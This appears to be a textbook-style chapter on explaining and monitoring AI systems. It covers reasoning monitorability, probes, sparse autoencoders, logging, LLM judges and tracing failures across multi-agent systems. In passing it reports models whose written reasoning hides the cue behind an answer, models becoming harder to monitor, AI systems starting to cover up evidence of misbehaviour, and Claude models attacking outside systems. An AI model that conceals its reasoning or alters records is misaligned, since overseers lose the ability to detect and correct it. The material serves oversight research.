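Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better in these tests than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. This supports METR's view, but that view depends on the model needing to write things down, which is becoming less true.

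### The models of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. Most of the gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed when the researchers compared longer texts of equal length.

It stayed open on two of the tasks. In one, which used health questions, a planted cue shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning presented what looked like an independent argument. Yet Astra's final answers on this task cited the cue more often than its predecessor's did. Young found the opposite pattern, so an investigator shouldn't assume that the reasoning always reveals more than the answer.

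Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI tested this by preventing the model from reasoning and giving it tasks such as questions it had to answer immediately with a number. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Anthropic has observed a similar change, and Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, although its reasoning remained legible and informative. METR's argument still applies to tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning, but there are fewer of those.

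A related measure is *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model that can change the form of its reasoning on request might also be able to leave something out, though this doesn't show that it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI released Astra because it was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions in other tests. The company accepts that monitors can miss some misbehaviour and is investigating methods that don't rely on the text.

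Outsiders have trouble comparing these results across companies. Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose against five indicators, including whether people can read the reasoning and how much the reasoning improves a monitor. Each indicator had been reported by at least one developer, but no developer reported all five, and they used different tests. Public tests could make comparison easier. For instance, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the tests by Guan and colleagues to another developer's model, Beam, and finds that Beam matches GLM-5.3-Flash on the tasks about solution steps.

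A customer of these companies may be unable to repeat any of the tests because developers often withhold the raw reasoning. They worry that competitors could train models on it and that it may contain dangerous information missing from the final answer.

### Probes

Anyone with a model's weights can use a *probe* to look for information that the text leaves out. A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input. The simplest kind is a logistic regression, like the linear credit score, but it uses the activations at one layer instead of income and debt.

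To detect unsupported statements, the insurer could collect 2,000 of the assistant's past answers, have employees mark which ones the policy supports, and fit the probe's weights to the activations that the model produced at the end of each answer. The probe adds very little computation, so it could check every answer.

A probe is limited to the property someone chose to train it on, and it may learn to detect something else instead. If unsupported answers in the sample tended to be long, the probe might detect length. It might also detect information that the network holds but doesn't use. Investigators can test whether the network uses the information by moving the activations in the direction given by the probe's weights and checking whether the model's output changes, as with the concept vectors described earlier for images.

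### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for concepts that nobody has specified in advance. Single activations are hard to interpret because a network appears to represent more concepts than it has activations, so that each activation takes part in many of them. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of *features*, most of which are zero for any given token, and then tries to reconstruct the originals:

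f = max(0, W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

training error = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

The W and b terms are values that the autoencoder learns, f is the list of features and â is the reconstruction. The first part of the error penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features at once. A layer with 4,000 activations might get 60,000 features, of which perhaps 50 are active on one token. A person or another language model then reads the texts that most strongly activate a feature and names it, for example "water damage".

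A feature's name is an interpretation and can be wrong. A feature called "water damage" might also respond to leaking batteries that nobody saw among the examples. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and anything it loses will be missing from the explanation.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether these features were useful in practice for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. An ordinary probe on the activations did better than probes that used only a few of the autoencoder's features, most clearly on the unfamiliar requests. This is serious evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect a known target, but weaker evidence against using them to discover something unexpected, since no one can train a probe until they have thought of what to look for.

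By December of that year the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving particular problems and measuring progress by experiment. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes this change.

### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* tries to show how features combine to produce one output. Researchers first train substitutes for the model's feed-forward networks, built from sparse features like those of an autoencoder. They run a prompt, record which features are active and calculate how much each one adds to the features after it:

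contribution of feature i to feature j = (activation of i) × (strength of the link from i to j)

The software keeps the attention weights fixed at the values the real model produced, so the graph doesn't explain why an attention head attended to one word and not another. The software discards weak links, and the researchers group similar features by hand. They can then suppress a group in the real model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

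Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the total at around 92, and another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Together they produced 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method children learn at school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

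The model described a correct way to add, but it had calculated the answer differently. Its description probably came from the many explanations of arithmetic in the training data. The description would also have done well in the earlier prediction test, because someone who followed it would correctly predict the model's answers to other sums.

The researchers said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, a graph captured only part of the calculation, and the published examples were mostly successes. An insurer could not rely on this method to explain each disputed answer, but it might help a developer investigate one important failure.

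### Internal methods in use

Anthropic's team has since changed its priorities too. It used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, but Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. This work includes reading activations to catch misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and investigating real incidents, including some in which Claude models attacked other organisations' computer systems. These investigations often depend on finding out what the model was representing internally when it acted, which its written reasoning may not reveal.

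Banks have also begun to experiment with these methods. Tatsat and Shater (2025), both at Barclays, describe in *Beyond the Black Box* what they believe is the first use of them in finance. Their experiments cover trading strategies, bias, detecting invented statements and classifying financial text as positive or negative. The trade publication Risk.net published the paper in September 2026. A month later, Mannix (2026) reported in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* that the bank had built a system that reads agents' internal activity and flags those about to do something risky. Mannix calls it a research setup, so it isn't evidence that the method works on live transactions.

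A bank can use this approach only if it can read the model's activations. If it rents a model through an interface that returns only text, it would have to rely on the vendor to run a probe.

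## Logging and monitoring large language models

An insurer that rents its model can keep a log of what it sends to the model and what comes back, even though it can't probe the activations. A credit model needs only a short log, because the applicant's details and the model's version are enough to recalculate the score. An LLM needs a longer one, because its answer also depends on instructions, documents and settings that may change from week to week. *Observability* is the ability to work out what a running system did from its records.

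### One complete entry

Suppose the insurer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers floods. A useful log entry for that answer might look like this:

| Field | Recorded value | Why the insurer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and conversation | 3 November 2026, 14:02; conversation 9077, first message | To find the entry and any earlier messages |
| Prompt | "Am I covered if the river floods my kitchen?" | To know what the customer asked |
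| Instruction version | 31 | To link a change in answers to a change in the company's instructions |
| Retrieved documents | Home policy, edition 7, clause 12 (burst pipes); brochure, edition 2, page 4 | To see what the model had to work from |
| Model requested | example-model | To check the software's configuration |
| Model that answered | example-model-2026-09-14 | To link a change in answers to a new model version |
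| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.3; limit of 400 tokens; seed 71 | To run the question again under the same conditions |
| Output | "Yes. Your policy covers flood damage under clause 12." Finished normally | To know what the customer read, and whether a limit cut it short |
| Filter verdicts | Personal data: passed. Source check: failed, warning only | To find out whether a safeguard worked |
| Tokens and cost | 3,000 in, 15 out; $0.006 | To notice waste and runaway prompts |
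| Delay | 1.8 seconds | To notice slow service |
| Errors | None | To separate technical failures from bad answers |
| User feedback | Thumbs up | To find answers that customers disliked |

The entry shows that the search software never retrieved clause 19 of this policy, which excludes floods. Without the list of retrieved documents, an engineer might have blamed the model and replaced it. The source check detected a problem, but someone had configured it to warn without blocking the answer. The customer's thumbs up is not evidence that the answer was accurate, because she had been hoping for a yes.

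The edition numbers matter because the insurer may reword clause 12 next month, and the clause number would then lead an investigator to the wrong text. Instructions need version numbers for the same reason. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding tool, Claude Code, to be less wordy. Combined with other changes to the instructions, this made the tool's code worse, and the company reversed it four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that this instruction was one of three product changes behind the complaints, and that the model's weights were unaffected. A log that included only the model's name would not have recorded the change.

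### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Engineers can't easily combine logs from different programs if each program has its own names for the fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for software records, has therefore drawn up conventions for generative AI. They treat each call to a model as a *span*, which is one timed step in a task. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists fields that include these:

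| Field | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The kind of call, such as chat | Required |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model the software asked for | Required if available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that answered | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.request.temperature` | The temperature setting | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | The length of the input | Recommended |
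| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The conversation sent to the model | Only if the operator opts in |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | The model's answer | Only if the operator opts in |

Each document search has its own span. If the operator opts in, that span lists the documents, but only an identifier and a relevance score are required for each, so the insurer has to keep old editions of the documents itself. The insurer can also add its own fields for filter decisions and user feedback.

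By default, the conventions leave out the instructions, the prompt and the answer, which are often long and may contain personal information. An insurer using the default settings would know how long the flood answer took and how many tokens it used, but would not have its text. The insurer could attach the text to the span, an approach OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing before release. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span.

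The conventions are still changing. One version replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to a timeline by the database company Greptime (2026). A dashboard that still searched for the old name would find no new calls and might display a zero instead of an error. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and on 21 August that repository still had the status "Development" and no official release. Wang, whose company TrueFoundry sells software that exports records in this format, recommends adopting the conventions now but keeping to a fixed version and testing which fields a system produces.

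### Why a log may not allow replay

An engineer who investigates the flood answer will want to ask the question again under the same conditions. The first obstacle is the random choice of each token. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the probabilities, p, favour the tokens with the highest scores, z:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% probability of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

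In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight.

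The cause is a combination of rounding and batching. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

The order of the additions changes because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently depending on the batch's size, which varies with how many other people are using the service at that moment. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can decide between two tokens with almost equal scores. The texts then diverge further, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Another common explanation is that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor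 and got exactly the same result each time.

Adding the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size fixes this. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the service was slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the faster of two fixed-order versions, compared with 26 seconds normally.

Server load can also change whether an answer is right or wrong. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. The two serving programs they tested, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes, but these took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The paper's method took at most 1.17 times as long.

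The deterministic modes also have gaps. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four configurations of these modes on two models. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four produced identical scores in every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four produced some mismatches when the batch changed, and also when the server split the prompt differently or reused stored calculations. The test compared scores bit for bit, so many of these mismatches might not have changed the text.

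A *seed* makes the random choice of tokens repeatable, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that it doesn't control the effects of batching, so it doesn't solve the problem. Only the server's operator can switch on a deterministic mode, and *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that operators mostly reserve such modes for debugging and verification because they are slower. A customer of a hosted model should therefore treat a replay as a sample. If the insurer asks the flood question 50 times and gets the wrong answer 45 times, it has found a systematic fault. An error that appeared only once in 50 replays would still matter, but a single replay would probably not reveal it.

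### Models that change or disappear

Replay also requires the same model, and a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that this can happen even with a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, because the provider may change the configuration and still consider it the same model.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to detect such changes. Their software sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary a little from request to request, so the software averages several requests from each of two periods and compares the averages:

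S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

The software tests whether S is larger than chance would produce by repeatedly shuffling the requests between the two periods and recalculating S. In tests on models with known alterations, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

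The researchers monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months. At six of the providers, they found 36 likely changes, a little over one per model per year. The method can't distinguish new weights from new server software. It also needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the models they could reach on one large marketplace returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need log-probabilities. It finds prompts for which a tiny change in the model noticeably alters the mix of answers.

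A change may also affect only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. An insurer's log would have shown the same model name throughout.

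Providers eventually withdraw models. OpenAI marks a model as deprecated when it announces the retirement, and the model stops accepting requests through the standard interface on its shutdown date. For example, the GPT-5 version dated 7 August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, according to a list quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. After a model shuts down, even a company with perfect records of its prompts and settings can no longer reproduce the model's answers, so it should run any tests it needs for open complaints before then.

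### What a log leaves open

Even an exact replay would reproduce the flood answer without explaining it. The log entry shows that the model received a clause about burst pipes and a page from a brochure, and that it answered yes. The entry would be the same whether the model misread the clause, relied on a careless phrase in the brochure, or ignored both and repeated something common in its training data.

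A log can also include the model's written reasoning, if the provider supplies it, but that reasoning may omit what influenced the answer. To identify the cause, the insurer would have to rerun the question without the clause, without the brochure page, and without either, as in the removal tests described earlier. The log makes this possible by recording which documents the model received and what it originally answered.

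### Monitoring without a right answer

A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but the insurer has no list of correct answers to its customers' questions. The insurer therefore has to combine weaker evidence from rules, user signals, LLM judges and human reviewers.

Rules take so little compute that they can run on every answer. Software can check that an answer cites an existing clause, stays within a length limit and doesn't contain another customer's policy number. After the bug with foreign characters, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. But a rule can't easily detect a fluent answer that cites a real clause and misstates its meaning.

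User signals include thumbs down, rephrased questions and requests to speak to a person. They can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations missed a decline in Claude's quality, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and users' reports helped engineers isolate the bugs. However, the early reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and the company had the same difficulty in 2026. Users also can't report errors they don't recognize.

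An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another system's outputs. It can read every conversation, but its mistakes can distort the results in a consistent direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half the assistant's answers are correct, the judge reports 60%:

reported accuracy = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

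Someone who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

true accuracy = (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5

The error rates come from a set of answers that people have also graded. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds that those people make mistakes too, so the rates may measure agreement with a particular reviewer instead of accuracy. The insurer could have two claims specialists grade the same answers and discuss any they grade differently.

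Recent tests have found substantial errors in LLM judges. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), an LLM judge disagreed with human labels on 13.6% of an existing set of texts and 12.4% of a newer sample. Its most common mistake on the existing set was labeling harmless text as hateful. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several.

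The examples in a judge's prompt can bias its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the mix of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples shown to the judge. Examples weighted towards "yes" raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. Examples weighted equally far towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four sets of them. Balancing removes the inflation, but the judge may still be wrong about individual answers.

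Stronger judges help, but they can still be biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless padding to answers and measured how far this biased eight judges. The bias fell from 0.547 for a small Qwen model to about 0.13 for a MiniMax model. Using several judges may add little if they make the same errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when their errors are identical. The paper found that assuming independent errors predicted panel accuracy poorly.

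The insurer should therefore log the judge's model and prompt version with each verdict. Otherwise, an update to the judge could look like an improvement in the assistant.

### Finding rare failures

Human reviewers can read only a small share of conversations. Suppose the assistant has 100,000 conversations in a month, and 100 of them contain a seriously wrong answer. If reviewers read a random 1%, each bad conversation has a 99% chance of escaping the sample:

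chance of at least one bad conversation = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

So in more than a third of such months, the reviewers would read 1,000 conversations and find no problems. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to read nearly 3,000.

A judge can search all 100,000. Suppose it catches 95% of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

correct flags = 0.95 × 100 = 95

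false flags = 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998

share of flags that are correct = 95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

More than 95% of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the judge's error rates look low. If the insurer automatically blocked every flagged answer, it would block about 21 harmless ones for each bad one. The judge is still useful as a filter. Reviewers who read all 2,093 flagged conversations would find 95 bad ones, while a random sample of the same size would contain about two.

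The judge is much less useful for estimating how common bad answers are. It flags 2.093% of conversations, and subtracting the false flags gives the correct total of 100. But if the insurer believes the false-flag rate is 1.9% when it is really 2%, the corrected estimate rises to about 207:

(0.02093 − 0.019) / (0.95 − 0.019) ≈ 0.00207

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-flag rate has doubled the estimate. To measure the rate with a standard error that small, people would have to grade about 20,000 good conversations. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. According to the paper, most existing systems treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections.

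The insurer should still read a random sample of unflagged conversations, because the judge may miss an entire kind of error. But the five bad conversations the judge missed in this example are scattered among about 98,000, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them. The insurer can better estimate the miss rate by giving the judge conversations with known errors, including some written for the test.

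### Privacy

Reviewers and judges need the text of conversations, which may mention illnesses, debts or details of a burglary. Restricting access protects customers but makes faults harder to find. During the investigation of the 2025 bugs, Anthropic's privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the problems, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

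Retention involves a similar conflict. If the insurer deletes all text after 30 days, it can't investigate when the customer who asked about floods in November complains after a kitchen flood in March. If it keeps everything for years, a security breach could expose far more people. Separate storage lets the insurer delete most text early, keep conversations linked to a complaint or a claim, and retain the model versions, delays and filter results for longer. The law may also set minimum periods for some records.

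A company can also study its logs without having employees read individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this. Claude summarizes the conversations, the system groups similar ones, and Claude analyses the groups. Willison (2024) explains that the system is meant to filter out private details long before a person sees the groups. An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with a particular kind of code, but not who they are.

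Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to identify coordinated abuse and to look for unexpected problems after new features launched. *What LLM Users Want* reports that Clio also found groups of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifier had wrongly flagged, and others it had missed.

This approach is better at revealing patterns than at catching isolated mistakes. The 100 wrong answers about floods might go unnoticed in a large group labelled "questions about home insurance", because a summary of a wrong answer can look just like a summary of a right one. The original text also still needs to be handled securely, since a model has to read each conversation to summarize it, and the privacy of the summaries depends on that model leaving out identifying details.

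## Tracing several agents and finding the step that failed

Each call to a model produces one log entry. Several agents sharing a task may make dozens of calls, and one agent's mistake may only become visible in another agent's work. An investigator then has to find which entries belong to the task and how the mistake passed from one agent to another.

### Linking the spans

A trace records one task from start to finish as a set of linked spans, the timed steps described earlier. In OpenTelemetry's format, each span has its own identifier, an identifier for the whole task, and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. Software gathers the spans with the same task identifier and uses the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree.

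Suppose a travel company uses three AI agents, and a customer writes, "Book my flight to the Lisbon conference." The organisers have moved the conference from 14 May to 21 May, but the company's saved notes about the customer still give the old date.

| Span | Parent | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Orchestration software | Receives the customer's request |
| 2 | 1 | Planning agent | Works out the travel date |
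| 3 | 2 | Planning agent | Reads the saved notes: conference on 14 May |
| 4 | 1 | Search agent | Receives "Lisbon, 14 May" |
| 5 | 4 | Search agent | Queries the flight database and gets six flights |
| 6 | 1 | Booking agent | Receives the cheapest of the six |
| 7 | 6 | Booking agent | Buys a non-refundable ticket for 14 May |

If each agent kept a separate log, none of the three logs would contain an error. The planning agent read its notes successfully, the search agent ran a valid search, and the booking agent bought the ticket it was told to buy. An engineer who started from the customer's complaint would probably suspect the booking agent. To go further back, she would have to find the right search among the thousands made that day, and the search log might not include the customer's name. With the linked trace, she can start at span 7 and work back to span 3, where "14 May" first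 appears.

The parent identifiers show which step started which, but not where a piece of information came from. Spans 2, 4 and 6 all have the same parent, so the tree alone doesn't show that the booking agent's date came from the planning agent. The engineer has to compare the text in the spans, which she can't do if the company stored only times and token counts. The links also depend on every program passing on the identifiers. If an outside vendor runs the booking agent and gives each job a new task identifier, the trace stops at the hand-over.

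### What a linked trace leaves out

The planning agent could have checked the conference website or asked the customer to confirm the date. It did neither, so the trace has no span for either action. The company can record which tools were available at each step. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that scores for a single step are informative only alongside such a list and the facts the agent had at the time. But the list doesn't show which options the agent considered.

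The trace also starts too late to show how the date got into the notes. Another task may have saved it in January under a different task identifier, or an employee may have typed it in without creating a span. If the company stored a time and a task identifier with every note, the engineer could find out where the date came from. She also needs a copy of the note as the agent read it, because somebody may have corrected it since. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), includes memory events among the things to record, along with plans, tool calls and the signals agents use to coordinate. It lists coordination between agents among the field's main gaps.

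An agent's written reasoning can fill some of these gaps, but it is only the agent's own account. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend matching each stated intention to the tool call and result that followed. If the booking agent wrote "I have confirmed the date with the customer" and no span records a message to her, that mismatch is a finding.

An agent with access to the records might also change them. According to an October 2026 summary in *Updates*, the evaluator METR's list of its posts, AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and companies should treat observability tools as security-critical. The travel company should therefore have the orchestration software write the trace and give the agents no permission to edit it. Monitoring software also has weaknesses. Later in October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three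 weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Grading whole runs

Someone still has to read the trace. Chaduvula and colleagues gave this job to an LLM judge and compared the results with feature attribution.

They first tested attribution on single predictions from models that classified job advertisements as IT or not IT. The stability of the word rankings, measured as a correlation, averaged 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. The abstract gives only the 0.86, as evidence that attribution is stable for single predictions. The lower figure suggests that stability depends a good deal on the model, and neither figure measures faithfulness.

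For agents, the researchers used 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing or cancelling a booking, and 33 web research tasks. A single agent did each task, using OpenAI's o4-mini for the airline tasks and GPT-4.1 for the web tasks. GPT-5 then read the record of each run and marked six requirements as met or violated. The researchers didn't tell GPT-5 whether the run had succeeded, so that it wouldn't simply find fault with failed runs, but the record may sometimes have made the outcome obvious.

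| Requirement violated (airline tasks) | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions fit the customer's goal | 63% | 42% |
| Notices errors and recovers | 68% | 68% |
| Keeps track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% |
| Calls tools correctly | 32% | 45% |
| Chooses suitable tools | 26% | 29% |
| Follows a coherent plan | 21% | 13% |

State-tracking violations, such as when an agent cancels a flight and later acts as if the passenger still held the ticket, had the strongest link with failure. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs than in failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these errors are usually minor and that agents making them may be attempting more complex operations. An engineer who treated every flag as a cause of failure would waste time on such errors.

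The abstract reports that state-tracking problems reduce the probability of success by 49%. This is a relative fall. Runs without a violation succeeded 73.5% of the time and runs with one 37.5% of the time, a difference of 36 percentage points:

1 − 0.375 / 0.735 = 0.49

The figure also shows only a correlation. A difficult booking with many changes could cause an agent both to lose track and to fail. Better state tracking might then save fewer runs than we would expect from the figure.

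The samples are small too. The published rates are consistent with 10 violations in 19 failed runs and 6 in 31 successful ones. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if state tracking had nothing to do with success. But the study examined six requirements, and if none were related to success, the chance that at least one would look this strong is about 15%.

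The counts don't match the rest of the paper either. Its table of runs lists 28 successes and 22 failures, not 31 and 19. If three of the successes were really failures, the violation rates could be anywhere from 45% in failed runs and 21% in successful ones to 59% and 11%, depending on which three. State tracking would still be more of a problem in failed runs, but the exact figures aren't very reliable.

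The web tasks provide even less evidence, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. The judge found an unsuitable choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. Flagging 15 of the 33 runs at random would miss both successes 29% of the time, so this result is weak support for the paper's description of such mistakes as decisive.

Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted success on the airline tasks from the six flags and calculated SHAP values for it. The flag for fit with the customer's goal had the largest average value (0.47), followed by state tracking (0.42) and correct tool calls (0.41). The researchers conclude that attribution can summarize what matters across many runs but can't find where one run went wrong. This is surely true of six yes-or-no flags, which contain no information about steps. But the comparison with the judge is unfair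 because the judge had the full record. The study also didn't compare the steps the judge identified with steps chosen by people, so it doesn't establish how accurately the judge locates a failure.

The paper recommends keeping a *Minimal Explanation Packet*, which bundles an explanation with the evidence behind it and the results of checks on it. For the Lisbon booking, the packet might contain a one-line account of the stale date, spans 3 to 7, and a note of whether a rerun with the right date succeeded.

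### Naming the kinds of failure

Systems with several agents can fail in ways a single agent can't, such as when one agent withholds information from another. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents MAST, a list of 14 types of failure in three groups. Expert annotators developed the list by studying 150 traces.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's requirements; repeating finished steps; not knowing when to stop |
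| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input |
| Checking the work | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or incorrectly |

The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An LLM judge then applied the list to more than 1,600 traces from seven popular systems.

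The Lisbon booking would probably get at least two of these labels, because the planning agent didn't ask for clarification and nobody checked the date before paying. Counting the labels over a few hundred failed bookings could show the travel company whether to focus on instructions, hand-overs or final checks. The labels are less useful for repairing one booking, which requires knowing which step failed.

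### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known test of that ability. The benchmark contains failed runs in which people have marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a dataset of this kind with 184 failed runs, which two agent systems produced using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

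Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using an LLM to find the error. The LLM read the whole record at once, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly decided which half of the remaining record contained the error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of failures but the right step in only 14.2%.

Part of this gap comes from the measures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may act many times in a run, so a method can name the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent. In a run with four agents and 50 steps, a random guess would name the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 2% of the time. A step accuracy of 14.2% is therefore better than it looks when compared with guessing, but an engineer relying on it would usually start at the wrong step.

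TRAIL, a benchmark that Deshpande and colleagues released in 2025, instead tests whether a model can find *all* the errors in a trace and say what kind each one is. People marked 841 errors in 148 traces from software engineering and information retrieval, an average of nearly six per trace. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

*DCFA* (2026) argues for focusing on the decisive error because it is the most useful one to fix. That suits an engineer handling one customer's complaint. A complete list of errors is better for someone maintaining the system, since an error that did no harm in this run may cause the next failure.

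Later methods have superseded these 2025 results and have moved away from simply asking a general-purpose model which step failed. AgenTracer, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* uses for comparison, is a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 2,500 failed runs with the wrong step marked. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) uses a small program that gives every step an error score instead of producing a written answer. It is better than LLM-based methods at identifying the failed step on Who&When, and it takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. At that speed, a company could run it on every failure.

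StepFinder's score for a step depends partly on where the step falls in the run. If the decisive errors in Who&When tend to occur at particular points, using position would help on this benchmark but might hurt on the travel company's agents. *DCFA*, from September 2026, describes existing methods as often shallow and less accurate on long traces. It tries to improve on them by working out which steps depended on which before looking for the error.

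### Why blame is hard to assign

Even a perfect reader of traces might not agree with the benchmark, because researchers define the decisive step in different ways. A common definition, which *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) writes out formally, imagines correcting one agent's action and letting the run continue:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if the run succeeds after correcting agent i's action at step t, and 0 otherwise

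decisive step = the earliest t for which Δ(i, t) = 1

For the Lisbon booking, this definition picks out the planning agent's use of the old date. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failure step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. Under that definition, the failure step is the booking agent's purchase of a non-refundable ticket, because until then the booking agent could still have asked the customer to confirm the date.

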